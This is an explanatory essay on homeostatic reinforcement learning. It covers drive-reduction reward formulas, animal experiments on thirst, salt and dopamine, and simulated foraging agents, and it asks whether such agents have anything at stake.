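# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and whether it gives learned policies something at stake

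## What homeostatic reinforcement learning is and what having something at stake would mean

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a way of training an artificial agent, or of modelling an animal, in which reward depends on the condition of the learner's own body. The agent has internal quantities, such as stored energy or temperature, and earns reward when they move towards their target values. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how animals learn to keep themselves fed, watered and warm. Some proponents suggest that an agent that must keep itself in working order might come to act for its own sake, because it can fail and be worse off for failing. Critics from the enactive approach, which holds that mind and meaning arise from the activity by which living systems keep themselves going, object that the designer still picks the quantities, the targets and the penalty for missing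 them.

Roughly, an agent has something at stake if things can go well or badly for the agent itself, and not only by its builders' standards. Starving is bad for a mouse, but few people think that losing a game is bad for a chess program. It is hard to say whether a flat battery is bad for a trained robot without looking at how the training works.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For example, the agent might be a small robot that forages for scrap metal in a yard. It runs on a battery, its motor heats up under load, and its charging dock is at the top of a ramp. At each step, the robot's *state* consists of its location, the scrap nearby, its battery charge and its motor temperature. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or docking. Its state then changes, and it receives a *reward*, which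 is just a number. The *policy* is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action based on what it observes. If the policy is a neural network, learning adjusts the network's parameters, which are stored numbers, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

An action that brings no reward now may lead to a large one later. The robot is therefore trained to maximize a weighted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1, but only the next step or two matters when it is close to 0. Training usually runs in *episodes*, each of which starts from some initial state and ends at a time limit or a breakdown. The trainer then resets the robot for another try.

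Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that in the standard theory the designer decides in advance what the reward is for. The owner of the yard might give the robot one point for each piece of scrap. If the owner instead gave a point for each full turn on the spot, the same algorithm would produce a robot that spins.

### Homeostasis before machine learning

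Homeostasis is an organism's ability to keep its internal conditions fairly steady while its surroundings change. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, traces the modern idea to Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist who held that an organism needs a stable internal environment before it can live freely and independently. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926, using the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because internal conditions vary.

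*Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) recounts Cannon's own figures for how much regulated variables vary. Human body temperature normally moves between 36.3°C and 37.3°C over a day. A fall to 24°C is not always fatal, though it rules out activity, and a lasting temperature of 42–43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Blood glucose normally ranges from 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre, and serious symptoms begin at about 45. The body therefore normally stays within a band, and well outside that band are *viability limits*, the values beyond which the organism dies.

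The cyberneticists, who from the 1940s studied control in animals and machines together, made the single target value, or *set point*, the standard picture of homeostasis. Their model was the thermostat, which measures a temperature, compares it with the set point and acts to reduce the difference. Physiologists have argued about this picture ever since. Andrej Romanovsky, for example, denies that the brain region usually credited with holding the set point for body temperature makes any such comparison. He prefers the term "balance point", meaning the point at which many separate processes settle. A robot's set point is a number in a file, which anyone with access can change, but an animal's may be only an observer's summary of the value the animal defends.

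In 1943 the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow went further and proposed that purposeful behaviour is the same thing as behaviour under this kind of feedback control. Bechtel and Bich read them as claiming that all and only such systems have purposes of their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that they had left out the larger system that contains the feedback device and gives it its goal. For a mechanism in the body, that larger system is the organism, and for a thermostat it is presumably the household that wants to be warm. Much of the present disagreement over homeostatic agents is the same dispute applied to systems that learn.

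In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) tried to define survival without appealing to anyone's purposes. He reasoned that there ought to be an objective difference between a live horse and a dead one, since they "fetch quite different prices in the market". He proposed that each species has "essential variables", such as blood pressure, and that an animal survives as long as all of them stay within their limits. An observer can identify these variables by disturbing the animal. The system soon recovers from a large change in an inessential variable, but a large change in an essential one leads to ever greater deviations, until the "machine" has turned into something quite different. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within limits, as when a cat moves nearer to a fire that is burning low and further from one that is burning high.

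Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system could reach such behaviour without instructions. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled an electric current that pushed on the other magnets. The connection settings determined whether the magnets came to rest at the centre or swung away from it. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch stepped to another setting, with values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches offered 390,625 combinations. In one test with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection and the magnet swung away from the centre. The next three settings failed to bring it back, and the fourth succeeded.

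Ashby built the homeostat to find stability without a list of right answers, and it did. But he decided where the relay would close, and a magnet that passed 45 degrees did no damage. After a failure, the machine could search for a good setting as well as it could before.

The homeostat had no memory of which actions had helped in which situations. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, had tied learning to bodily need in 1943. In Hull's theory, a need is a departure of the body from its best state, a drive turns that need into motivated behaviour, and animals learn the actions that reduce their drives.

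### Reward as a fall in drive

Homeostatic reinforcement learning expresses Hull's idea mathematically. The agent is trained to keep certain quantities, its *regulated variables*, near target values called set points. To keep track of them, it needs some *interoception*, which means sensing its own internal state. The *drive* is a single number that measures how far the regulated variables are from their set points, so "drive" here also covers what Hull called need. The *homeostatic reward* is the fall in drive from one moment to the next.

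Suppose the scrap robot has set points of 80% for charge and 40°C for motor temperature, and its drive is the number of percentage points its charge is from 80 plus the number of degrees its motor is from 40. At the foot of the ramp it has 50% charge and a motor at 40°C, so its drive is 30. The climb takes it to 46% and 46°C, which raises its drive to 40 and gives a reward of −10. It then docks, charges to 70% and cools to 42°C, which lowers its drive to 12 and gives a reward of 28. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two steps together are worth −10 + 0.9 × 28, or 15.2. Sitting still for two steps and losing one point of charge at each is worth −1.9, so learning will favour the climb.

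Unlike a fixed reward for each piece of scrap, the value of charging now depends on the robot's condition. Ten points of charge are worth 10 to a robot at 50% and −10 to one already at 80%. This resembles the way food loses its appeal after a meal.

The robot's designer, though, chose the set points, decided that one percentage point of charge matters as much as one degree, and picked the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.2, the climb is worth −4.4 and sitting still is worth −1.2, so the same robot with the same set points would learn to stay at the foot of the ramp while its battery drained.

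### Why one might expect a stake, and why one might not

One reason to expect a homeostatic agent to have something at stake is that its reward depends on the state of its own body. In Yoshida and colleagues' words, the framework lets an agent learn to meet several needs "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". Nobody has to watch the scrap robot and score its behaviour. Yoshida and Man (2025) add in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* that the homeostatic quantities are "not arbitrarily defined", because the agent's viability and functioning depend on them. A robot with a real battery, for example, would stop if it ignored its charge. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials for much the same reason.

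A mouse does not choose its own body temperature. Ashby observed that an animal's species determines its essential variables and their limits, and a robot's design plays the same role for the robot. If hunger can matter to a mouse that did not choose its need for food, it is not obvious why a low battery could not matter to a robot that did not choose its need for charge.

The doubt is that a homeostatic reward is still a number computed from a formula someone wrote. If the battery variable were renamed "score", the learning algorithm would make exactly the same updates. If the target were set at 5%, the robot would learn just as competently to keep itself on the edge of stopping. It seems impossible to make 43°C good for a mouse without changing the mouse, because the harm at that temperature follows from what the mouse is made of and how its parts depend on one another. This argument seems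 to me not to rely on origins, and it is probably the better reply to the argument from parity. Its criterion is whether the standard could change while the system stayed the same.

 Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactive theorist, has pressed a related complaint: robots that regulate a variable still lack the precariousness of living things.

### Vulnerability, precariousness and intrinsic norms

Talk of stakes tends to run together three conditions that the scrap robot can help to pull apart.

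*Vulnerability* is the condition in which poor regulation reduces the agent's ability to go on regulating itself. As Yoshida and Man put it, "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". The scrap robot is vulnerable if its motor weakens as the battery drains, because it may not get up the ramp at all if it leaves charging too late. It would not be vulnerable if low charge merely lowered the reward and the motor ran at full strength until the last moment. Vulnerability is easy to program. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until another agent feeds it, and the episode ends if its energy falls below −1. Losing movement does limit what the agent can do next, but the researchers chose both thresholds.

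A system is *precarious* if its processes would run down unless its own activity kept renewing them. The usual example is a living cell, which constantly rebuilds the membrane and molecular machinery that allow it to keep rebuilding. The scrap robot is mostly not precarious, because it could be switched off, stored for a year and recharged, and it would work as before. Its power supply comes close, since the robot stays charged only by returning to the dock, but its wheels, wiring and memory don't depend on those trips. A more precarious robot would have parts that decayed within days unless it used the scrap it gathered to remake them.

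An *intrinsic norm* is a standard of success or failure that arises from a system's own organisation rather than from a designer or observer. The robot's 40°C set point is clearly not one. The temperature at which the insulation on its motor windings melts is a harder case, because no one can change it by editing a file. But a melting point alone is not a norm, since candle wax also melts without failing at anything. On the enactive view, melting is a failure only for a system that depends on its own continued activity to exist, and this precariousness turns a physical limit into a norm. Someone who rejects that view might accept the melting point as a norm for any machine that needs its motor to keep going.

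### Maintaining a body and maintaining a policy

A robot that maintains its body well may still do nothing to preserve its policy, which is stored in memory as a set of parameters. When the scrap robot docks, its battery charges but the parameters don't change. They also stay the same if the battery runs flat, and an engineer can then copy them into a new robot.

Training widens the gap between what happens to the simulated body and what happens to the policy. In the simplest of Yoshida and Man's environments, the simulation stops and resets once an agent has spent ten steps in a row at low energy. The policy carries over into the next episode after what one might call the agent's death, and the failure becomes part of the experience used to improve it.

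The policy took its current form because of its effects on the regulated variables. Those effects also help to keep it in place as long as learning continues. If docking stopped lowering the drive, the robot would gradually learn to do something else. This falls short of full self-maintenance, because the learning algorithm would preserve a habit of spinning on the spot equally well if spinning brought reward, and the policy stays in memory if the robot does nothing and learning stops.

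A *self-maintaining policy* would persist because acting on it renews the conditions that produce it. A footpath across a meadow persists in this way because people choose to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. If they stop for a summer, the path grows over. Such a pattern need not be good for the body that has it. Smoking, for example, can sustain itself in a similar way while damaging the smoker's lungs. So evidence that an agent keeps its battery charged is not by itself evidence that its policy is self-maintaining, and an agent with a self-maintaining policy may fail to keep its battery charged.

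### Three questions for the evidence

Claims that a homeostatic agent has something at stake can draw on proofs, simulations, robots and models of habit, and these bear on different parts of the claim. Three questions help to sort them:

- Who fixed the variables, the set points and the penalty?
- Does failure reduce the agent's capacity to act or learn?
- Does the policy persist only because it is exercised?

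The engineer fixed the scrap robot's set points and drive, but not the physics of its battery. If low charge weakens the motor, failure reduces the robot's capacity to act. Whether failure also harms its capacity to learn depends on where the learning happens. If a computer in the office updates the parameters, it can still improve the policy of a robot stranded on the ramp. The policy also does not need to be used to persist, since it would survive the year in the cupboard.

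A favourable answer to one question does not imply a favourable answer to the others. For example, a programmer could add a rule that erases any part of the policy that goes unused. The policy would then last only as long as the robot used it, but the rule would have come from the programmer, just as the set points did.

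## The mathematics of rewarding a return to the set point, and how well it fits animals

The scrap robot's drive added its two deviations together. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out the general case. They published the formulas in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), then extended them and simulated several animal experiments in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Their main result is a proof that an agent which collects as much homeostatic reward as it can also keeps its deviations from the set point as small as it can. The proof takes only a few lines and uses almost nothing about bodies, so it gives little support to the idea that seeking reward and looking after oneself are the same activity.

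### The drive function

Suppose an agent has N regulated variables. Let hᵢ be the current value of the i-th variable and hᵢ* its set point, and let H stand for all the current values together. The drive is

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To compute it, take the size of each deviation, raise it to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. The reward, as before, is the fall in drive over one step:

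r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

The modeller picks the exponents m and n. With m = n = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from the set point. With m = n = 1 it is the plain sum of the deviations, as for the scrap robot. (The 2014 paper gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, which is a slip.)

The exponents determine how the value of a meal depends on the animal's condition. Ten points of charge are worth 10 to the scrap robot at both 50% and 20% charge, so its reward for charging doesn't grow as its charge falls. An animal's reward for food does grow with hunger, and Keramati and Gutkin capture this by requiring n to be greater than m, and m greater than 1. Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal is 2 units short of food and not thirsty. Its drive is 4. A portion that makes up one unit lowers the drive to 1, so the portion is worth 3. For an animal 4 units short of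 food, the same portion is worth 16 − 9, or 7. If the first animal is also 3 units short of water, the portion is worth only about 0.8, because most of the drive now comes from thirst.

These exponents also make the agent cautious. Two portions at once would be worth 4 to the first animal, so an even chance of two portions or none is worth 2 on average. That is less than the 3 it gets from one portion for certain. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal evidence for all of these patterns. For example, rats work harder for larger meals and when they are hungrier, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

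Euclidean distance fails the condition because its exponents are equal, so the modeller has to choose a different drive function to match the animals' behaviour. In the reviews *eLife* published with Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, one reviewer objected that such ad hoc parameters undermine the theory as an account of what an animal ought to do. Keramati and Gutkin suggest in the paper that evolution set the exponents and set points for each species. That is a reasonable answer for a rat, but in a simulation a researcher chooses these values.

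### Why maximizing reward minimizes deviation

Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive moments. An agent's discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice in this sum. D₁ appears as −D₁ and again as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and γ²D₂, which make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

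The agent cannot change D₀, which describes its condition before it acts. As long as γ is less than 1, the policy that maximizes its total reward is therefore the one that minimizes the discounted sum of its later deviations.

For example, suppose an agent with one regulated variable, a drive equal to the size of the deviation, and a γ of 0.9 starts 4 units from its set point. If its drive goes 4, 2, 0, 0, its discounted reward is 2 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8. If its drive goes 4, 6, 3, 0, its discounted reward is −2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3, or 3.13. The identity gives the same answers, which are 4 − 0.1 × 2 for the direct path and 4 − 0.1 × (6 + 0.9 × 3) for the detour.

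With γ at 1, both paths earn exactly 4, because the factor (1 − γ) is zero and only the starting and finishing drives matter. Similarly, a hill walker who earns a pound for every metre of descent and pays a pound for every metre of climb makes the same sum on every route between the same two points, because an equal descent offsets each extra climb. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent must discount the future for its reward to keep it stable. Otherwise it has no reason to avoid a detour through a dangerous state.

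In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin offered this as a reason why animals discount rewards. A reviewer replied that the explanation addressed "a problem that only arises in the proposed formalism", and this seems right. Without discounting, the agent recovers the reward it loses on a detour only because it is rewarded for changes in drive. If it were instead penalized by the full value of its drive at every step, the penalties would total 2 on the direct path and 9 on the detour, even without discounting. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

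The identity also holds for an agent that discounts far too steeply. The scrap robot with a γ of 0.2, which let its battery drain at the foot of the ramp, was minimizing its discounted deviations correctly. So proving that an agent minimizes this sum doesn't prove that it stays in good condition.

### The same policy from a plain cost

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called *reward shaping*. A careless bonus can ruin the task. If the scrap robot gained a point for every metre it moved towards its dock and lost nothing for moving away, it could earn points for ever by driving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. The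 agent then cannot gain from going round in circles, and the policies that were best before the bonus are still best after it.

Homeostatic reward contains a bonus of exactly this kind, as Yoshida and colleagues note. Let the potential of each state be minus its drive. The bonus is then D_t − γD_{t+1}, and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

D_t − D_{t+1} = (D_t − γD_{t+1}) − (1 − γ)D_{t+1}

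The part in the first brackets is the shaping bonus, which does not change which policy is best. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive at the next moment. So, leaving death aside, an agent rewarded for reducing its drive has the same best policy as an agent whose designer penalizes it for being away from its set points. Rewarding the fall in drive may change how quickly the agent learns, but its goal is still to minimize a penalty that somebody specified.

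Renaming the scrap robot's battery variable "score" wouldn't change how the robot learns, and the proof doesn't depend on what D measures either. If D were the number of dirty plates in a kitchen, a robot rewarded for each fall in D would minimize the discounted number of dirty plates, but we wouldn't conclude from this that dirty plates are bad for the robot.

Two of the *eLife* reviewers made related complaints. One observed that defining drive as distance from the set point, and reward as the reduction of drive, assumes what the theory was meant to prove. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding the words "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract. The other reviewer wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle, a rival theory on which organisms act to avoid improbable states. This reviewer found it "a little self-evident" that one can apply optimal control to homeostasis,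 and thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis should give rise to such control. That is also the harder question about stakes, because the formula defines reward for a learner that is already assumed to maximize it.

### What death costs

Keramati and Gutkin prove their result only for paths that end at the set point, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that dies on the way. In reinforcement learning, any reward after the end of an episode usually counts as zero. Under that convention, it matters a good deal whether the agent is penalized for its drive or rewarded for reducing it.

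Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent has a drive of 5. It can stay at 5 indefinitely or die at the next step with a drive of 10. If its reward at each step is minus its drive, staying alive is worth −5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or −50. Dying is worth only −10, because no penalties follow it, so the agent prefers to die. If its reward is instead the fall in drive, staying alive is worth 0 and dying is worth 5 − 10, or −5, so the agent prefers to live.

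The two rewards were supposed to favour the same policies, but here they don't, because they differ at the final step. The guarantee for shaping bonuses requires the potential to be zero once the episode is over, but the homeostatic reward leaves it at −10. If the designer reset it to zero, the agent would receive a bonus of 5 for dying and a penalty of 1, for a total of 4, and it would prefer death again.

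However, the homeostatic formula does not represent the loss of a life. An agent that dies at a drive of 10 gets −5 and then nothing. An agent that moves to 10 and stays there forever also gets −5, followed by endless zeros, which has the same value. The formula therefore treats death the same as staying forever at the last deviation.

That works fairly well for starvation, where the drive is high at death, but badly for accidents. Suppose the scrap robot rolls into the yard's crusher with its battery at 80% and its motor at 40°C. Its drive is then zero, so being destroyed earns as much reward as regulating perfectly forever. Likewise, an agent stuck at a drive of 5 would choose a fatal step that brought it to 2, since the step earns 3 and staying earns nothing. The agent in the earlier example preferred to live only because death happened to come at a drive of 10.

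A designer can fix this by adding a penalty for dying. Keramati and Gutkin mention an early version from 1994, in which Hugues Bersini punished an agent whenever its internal state left a predefined "viability zone". The designer then also has to decide how bad death is, and researchers have since compared several such choices in simulation.

One of the *eLife* reviewers objected that an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C dies and can never return to 37°C, so it makes little sense to explain discounting as a way of ruling out the round trip. Keramati and Gutkin answered with new simulations. Each agent had one internal variable, which had a set point of 0, started at 30, and could move one unit up or down at each step. The agent moved at random at first because it had learned nothing yet, but every step away from the set point brought a small punishment, which made the next such step less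 likely. One agent took a million steps without going beyond about 40. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61.

The simulations show that an agent can learn to turn back from extreme states without visiting them. But no value of the variable was lethal, and if there had been a lethal limit at 50, at least one agent would have crossed it. Keramati and Gutkin also report that the agents stayed within bounds with γ set to 1, so discounting cannot have kept them there.

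### Learning to warm up before the cold

The formula may still be right about animals, and the clearest evidence for it comes from a 1980 experiment on rats and alcohol. Every day, the experimenters gave each rat a distinctive cue and then injected it with ethanol, which lowers a rat's body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature fell markedly, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

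A thermostat could not respond to the cue this way, because there is no error to correct when the cue appears. The homeostatic formula shows why warming up early increases reward. With the exponents 4 and 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. Suppose a drug is about to cool the animal by 2 degrees, after which its temperature will return to normal. If the animal does nothing, its deviations are 0 and then 2, and its discounted reward with γ = 0.9 is −0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4), or −0.36. If it first warms itself by one degree, its deviations are 1 and 1, and the reward rises to −0.19, because squaring penalizes one large deviation more than two small ones. Keramati and Gutkin show that, when γ is close to 1, the best response is to warm up in advance by about half the expected fall.

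The result depends on the exponents. With the scrap robot's drive, doing nothing would have a value of −0.18 and warming up −0.19, so warming up in advance would be slightly worse than doing nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated this experiment with 500 agents, each of which could start a warming response or do nothing when it noticed the cue. On average, the agents learned to respond and then overshot when the ethanol didn't arrive. The researchers chose the model's parameters to match the eight training days, then used the same values to predict the days without ethanol and the day when the injections resumed. This is a fairer test than fitting all the data at once. But the agents had only two options, one of which was right, and almost any learner that finds cold unpleasant would learn the warming response and overshoot when the drug was missing. The experiment is therefore good evidence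 that regulation involves learning, but weaker evidence for this formula.

### Taste, salt and dopamine

Older theories of drive reduction had trouble explaining experiments in which food or water bypassed the mouth. In one experiment, thirsty pigeons learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although both would have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this by basing the reward on an estimate, from taste and other sensations, of how much the food or water will change the animal's internal state. The internal state itself still changes by the true amount. The estimate is zero for water delivered to the stomach, which has no taste there, and too high for saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't.

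This change is considerable because, in the version that fits animals, reward is the fall in drive the animal expects from what it senses, and reward and regulation are equivalent only if those expectations are right on average.

Salt provides a more detailed test. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they seek them out when they are short of sodium. They will also drink lithium chloride, which tastes much the same but does nothing for the shortage. They have little interest in potassium chloride. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), Duriez, Bergerot, Gutkin and colleagues built simulated rats with a single regulated variable for sodium. They adjusted the set point, the learning rate and several other parameters until the simulated rats shared the real ones' preference for sodium over potassium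 in a ten-minute test.

The team then compared the model with recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. When experimenters put a salt solution into the mouths of sodium-starved rats ten times, the first five infusions produced more dopamine than the last five. The model's prediction error fell in the same way. Sodium and lithium produced a clear response in both the rats and the model, but potassium did not.

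Duriez and colleagues had not used the dopamine recordings to set the parameters, so the agreement is some evidence for the model. But they rescaled the real and simulated signals to match at a reference point. They then found no statistically significant difference between the two, but each comparison used only five or six rats, so even a fairly poor model might pass that test. A sharper prediction is that a sodium-starved rat with only lithium to drink will learn that the lithium doesn't help and stop drinking. Duriez and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to observe the drive function. A brain signal that varies with sodium might represent the drive or just the sodium level.

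### Signals of real and virtual need

There is now good evidence that animals can learn to estimate what a drink will do from their body's actual recovery. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, deprived mice of water overnight and then let them drink for five minutes. About 22% of the dopamine neurons they recorded became active as the mice licked. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone, a second wave of activity involved 39% of the neurons. Salty water that dehydrates the animal produced no such increase, while fresh water infused directly into the stomach did. The signal reached the dopamine neurons through the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body's internal state, and silencing the relevant hypothalamic neurons blocked it.

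Grove and colleagues also varied the taste of a fluid independently of its later effects on hydration. Mice quickly learned to prefer whichever fluid rehydrated them, but failed to learn this if the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. This is close to what the homeostatic theory requires, which is a learning signal that depends on real recovery. The results fit less well with a single drive, because the formula pools every need into one number, while the dopamine neurons that responded to absorbed water were largely different from those that responded to absorbed nutrients.

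The same dopamine neurons seem to serve both hunger and thirst when a cue merely predicts food or water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. Hungry mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, and thirsty mice did roughly the reverse. Most of the recorded neurons responded to both tones, but more strongly to the one that matched the animal's need.

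The team then artificially stimulated neurons that promote hunger in mice that had eaten their fill. The response to the food tone rose to about one and a half times its level in mice that had gone without food overnight, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. Under Keramati and Gutkin's exponents, hunger should reduce the value of water, although mice that aren't thirsty are a poor test of that. More importantly, the experiment shows that a hunger signal can raise the response to food even when the body isn't short of food.

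*On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 paper, cites research in which animals partly had to learn in which states of need an outcome was valuable. The basic formula leaves out this learning, because it changes the value of food as soon as the animal's hunger changes. Keramati and Gutkin had themselves noted that habits do not adjust to a change in a specific need without new experience.

### Overeating and addiction

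*eLife* at first rejected the 2014 paper, partly because its editors objected that people and many animals do things that do not serve homeostasis, such as overeating and taking drugs. It is not obvious why so many animals would behave this way if they are built to return to their set points.

Keramati and Gutkin replied that such behaviour shows how the system can go wrong, and added a model of overeating to the paper. In the model, very tasty food brings an extra reward, T, on top of the reward for any fall in drive. A simulated animal that starts hungry stops eating ordinary food at its set point but keeps eating tasty food beyond it. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models drug-taking. Yoshida and colleagues describe the set point in this model as movable, and say that the model reproduces both escalating use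 and relapse.

The reply shows that the theory can accommodate these cases, but it leaves their cause ambiguous. When the drive is the square of the deviation and each bite adds K units of energy, the extra reward T has the same effect on behaviour as raising the set point by T/(2K). With K = 1 and T = 4, the animal eats as though its set point were 2 units higher. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the animal would behave the same way if it underestimated its reserves by T/(2K). So an overeater may be exceeding its true set point because of a bonus for taste, reaching a set point that has moved, or misjudging how full it is, and we cannot tell which from its eating alone.

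This matters for the question of stakes because the overeater succeeds by the formula's standard only if its set point has moved, yet its arteries are in the same condition either way. Similarly, if a cocaine user's set point has shifted far enough, each dose counts as a return to normal. Distance from a set point that the drug has moved therefore can't be what makes heavy drug use bad for someone.

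### What a good fit can show

Animals have something at stake, and on the whole the formula describes them fairly well, but it doesn't follow that an agent running the same formula has something at stake too. The mice with artificial hunger suggest why. They were well fed, yet their dopamine neurons responded to the food tone more strongly than those of mice that had really gone without food. Starvation is bad for a mouse because its cells run out of energy, and it would still be bad if an experimenter switched off every signal of hunger. The drive helps the mouse avoid starving, but it isn't what makes starving bad. Similarly, a laptop running an excellent model of how people with diabetes adjust their insulin would face none of the dangers of diabetes.

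Even very simple systems can also have a drive function. Keramati and Gutkin respond to physiologists who prefer balance points to set points by arguing that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because one can write an energy function for a system that settles at a balance point and treat the function's lowest point as the set point. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a marble in a bowl also has an energy function with a lowest point, and rolls back towards it after a push.

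A good fit does support the more modest claim that homeostatic reward is reasonable to try in a machine whose body can really fail. Animals seem to learn from something like an expected fall in drive, and they manage to look after several needs at once in a changing world. The failure has to come from the machine's body, since nothing in D makes an agent slower or weaker as its drive rises.

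## Simulated agents trained to keep their internal variables in range

In a simulation, the programmer designs both the agent's body and its drive. The body can weaken as its reserves fall, stop working at some limit, or keep working however low they get. Agents have learned to regulate themselves in all three cases, and some have learned to walk and forage while doing so. Whether they have anything to lose depends largely on what the programmer makes happen when they fail to regulate themselves.

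### A four-legged forager

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, built a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints to see whether it would balance its diet as real animals do. It lives in a walled arena with ten red food balls and ten blue ones. Its regulated variables are a red nutrient and a blue nutrient, each with a set point of 0. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second and lowers both nutrients by 0.00015, while eating a ball raises the matching nutrient by 0.1. If either nutrient goes below −1 or above 1, the animal dies and the episode ends.

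An animal that started at its set points and ate nothing would die after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes. To stay at its set points, it has to eat a ball of each colour roughly every 33 seconds. It can also die of overeating, since a surplus of ten balls of one colour takes it to the upper limit.

At every step the policy, a neural network, receives 69 numbers and outputs a turning force for each joint. Twenty-seven of the numbers describe the animal's posture and the position and speed of its joints. Another forty describe its surroundings. Each ball colour has twenty sensors, and each sensor covers an 18-degree slice of the arena and registers how close the nearest ball of that colour is, up to five metres. The last two numbers are the animal's interoception, the current levels of its nutrients.

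The drive is the square of the red deviation plus the square of the blue one. The reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for joint force and for tilting the torso away from upright. Before these penalties, an animal that has enough red but is half a unit short of blue gains 9 points by eating a blue ball, while an animal at both set points would lose 1 point by eating it.

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm. At first the network's outputs are nearly random and the legs twitch, but some twitches bring the torso to a ball. A second network learns to predict how much reward usually follows a given situation. When an action turns out better than predicted, the algorithm makes it a little more likely. It also limits how far the policy can change in each update. Ten simulations running in parallel collect up to 300,000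 steps between updates. The team ran 500 such rounds, for a total of up to 150 million steps, or nearly three months of simulated time.

No term in the reward function directly rewards walking, and the penalty on force by itself favours lying still. The simulated animals still learned to walk, steer towards food, and pick the colour they were short of. Yoshida and colleagues' overview of the field describes this kind of whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling internal states. Food is somewhere else, so an agent that needs it has to learn to move.

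The animals did get some help with standing up, though, because the experimenters added a penalty for tilting. If the simulator measures tilt in radians, an animal leaning by one radian, about 57 degrees, loses 0.005 points per step. An animal that is 0.1 short of both nutrients and not eating loses 0.006 points per step as its drive rises. For a slightly hungry animal, leaning that far therefore matters about as much as growing hungrier. Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostasis as the sole motivation in this kind of learning, but that fits the animals' foraging better than their posture, which the tilt penalty also encouraged.

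Other simulations have given such agents richer senses and more needs. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, trained agents in two benchmark environments and then added vision. The agents changed their behaviour with their internal state, and the features most salient in the sighted agent's network reflected what it needed to survive. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained a sighted forager to survive in a three-dimensional world where some food sustains it and some harms it. In *EVAAA* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a virtual environment for testing such agents, the agents regulate variables that include body temperature and tissue damage, and they can also smell and feel collisions. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* argues that an agent can keep acquiring new skills from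 bodily information and motivation alone.

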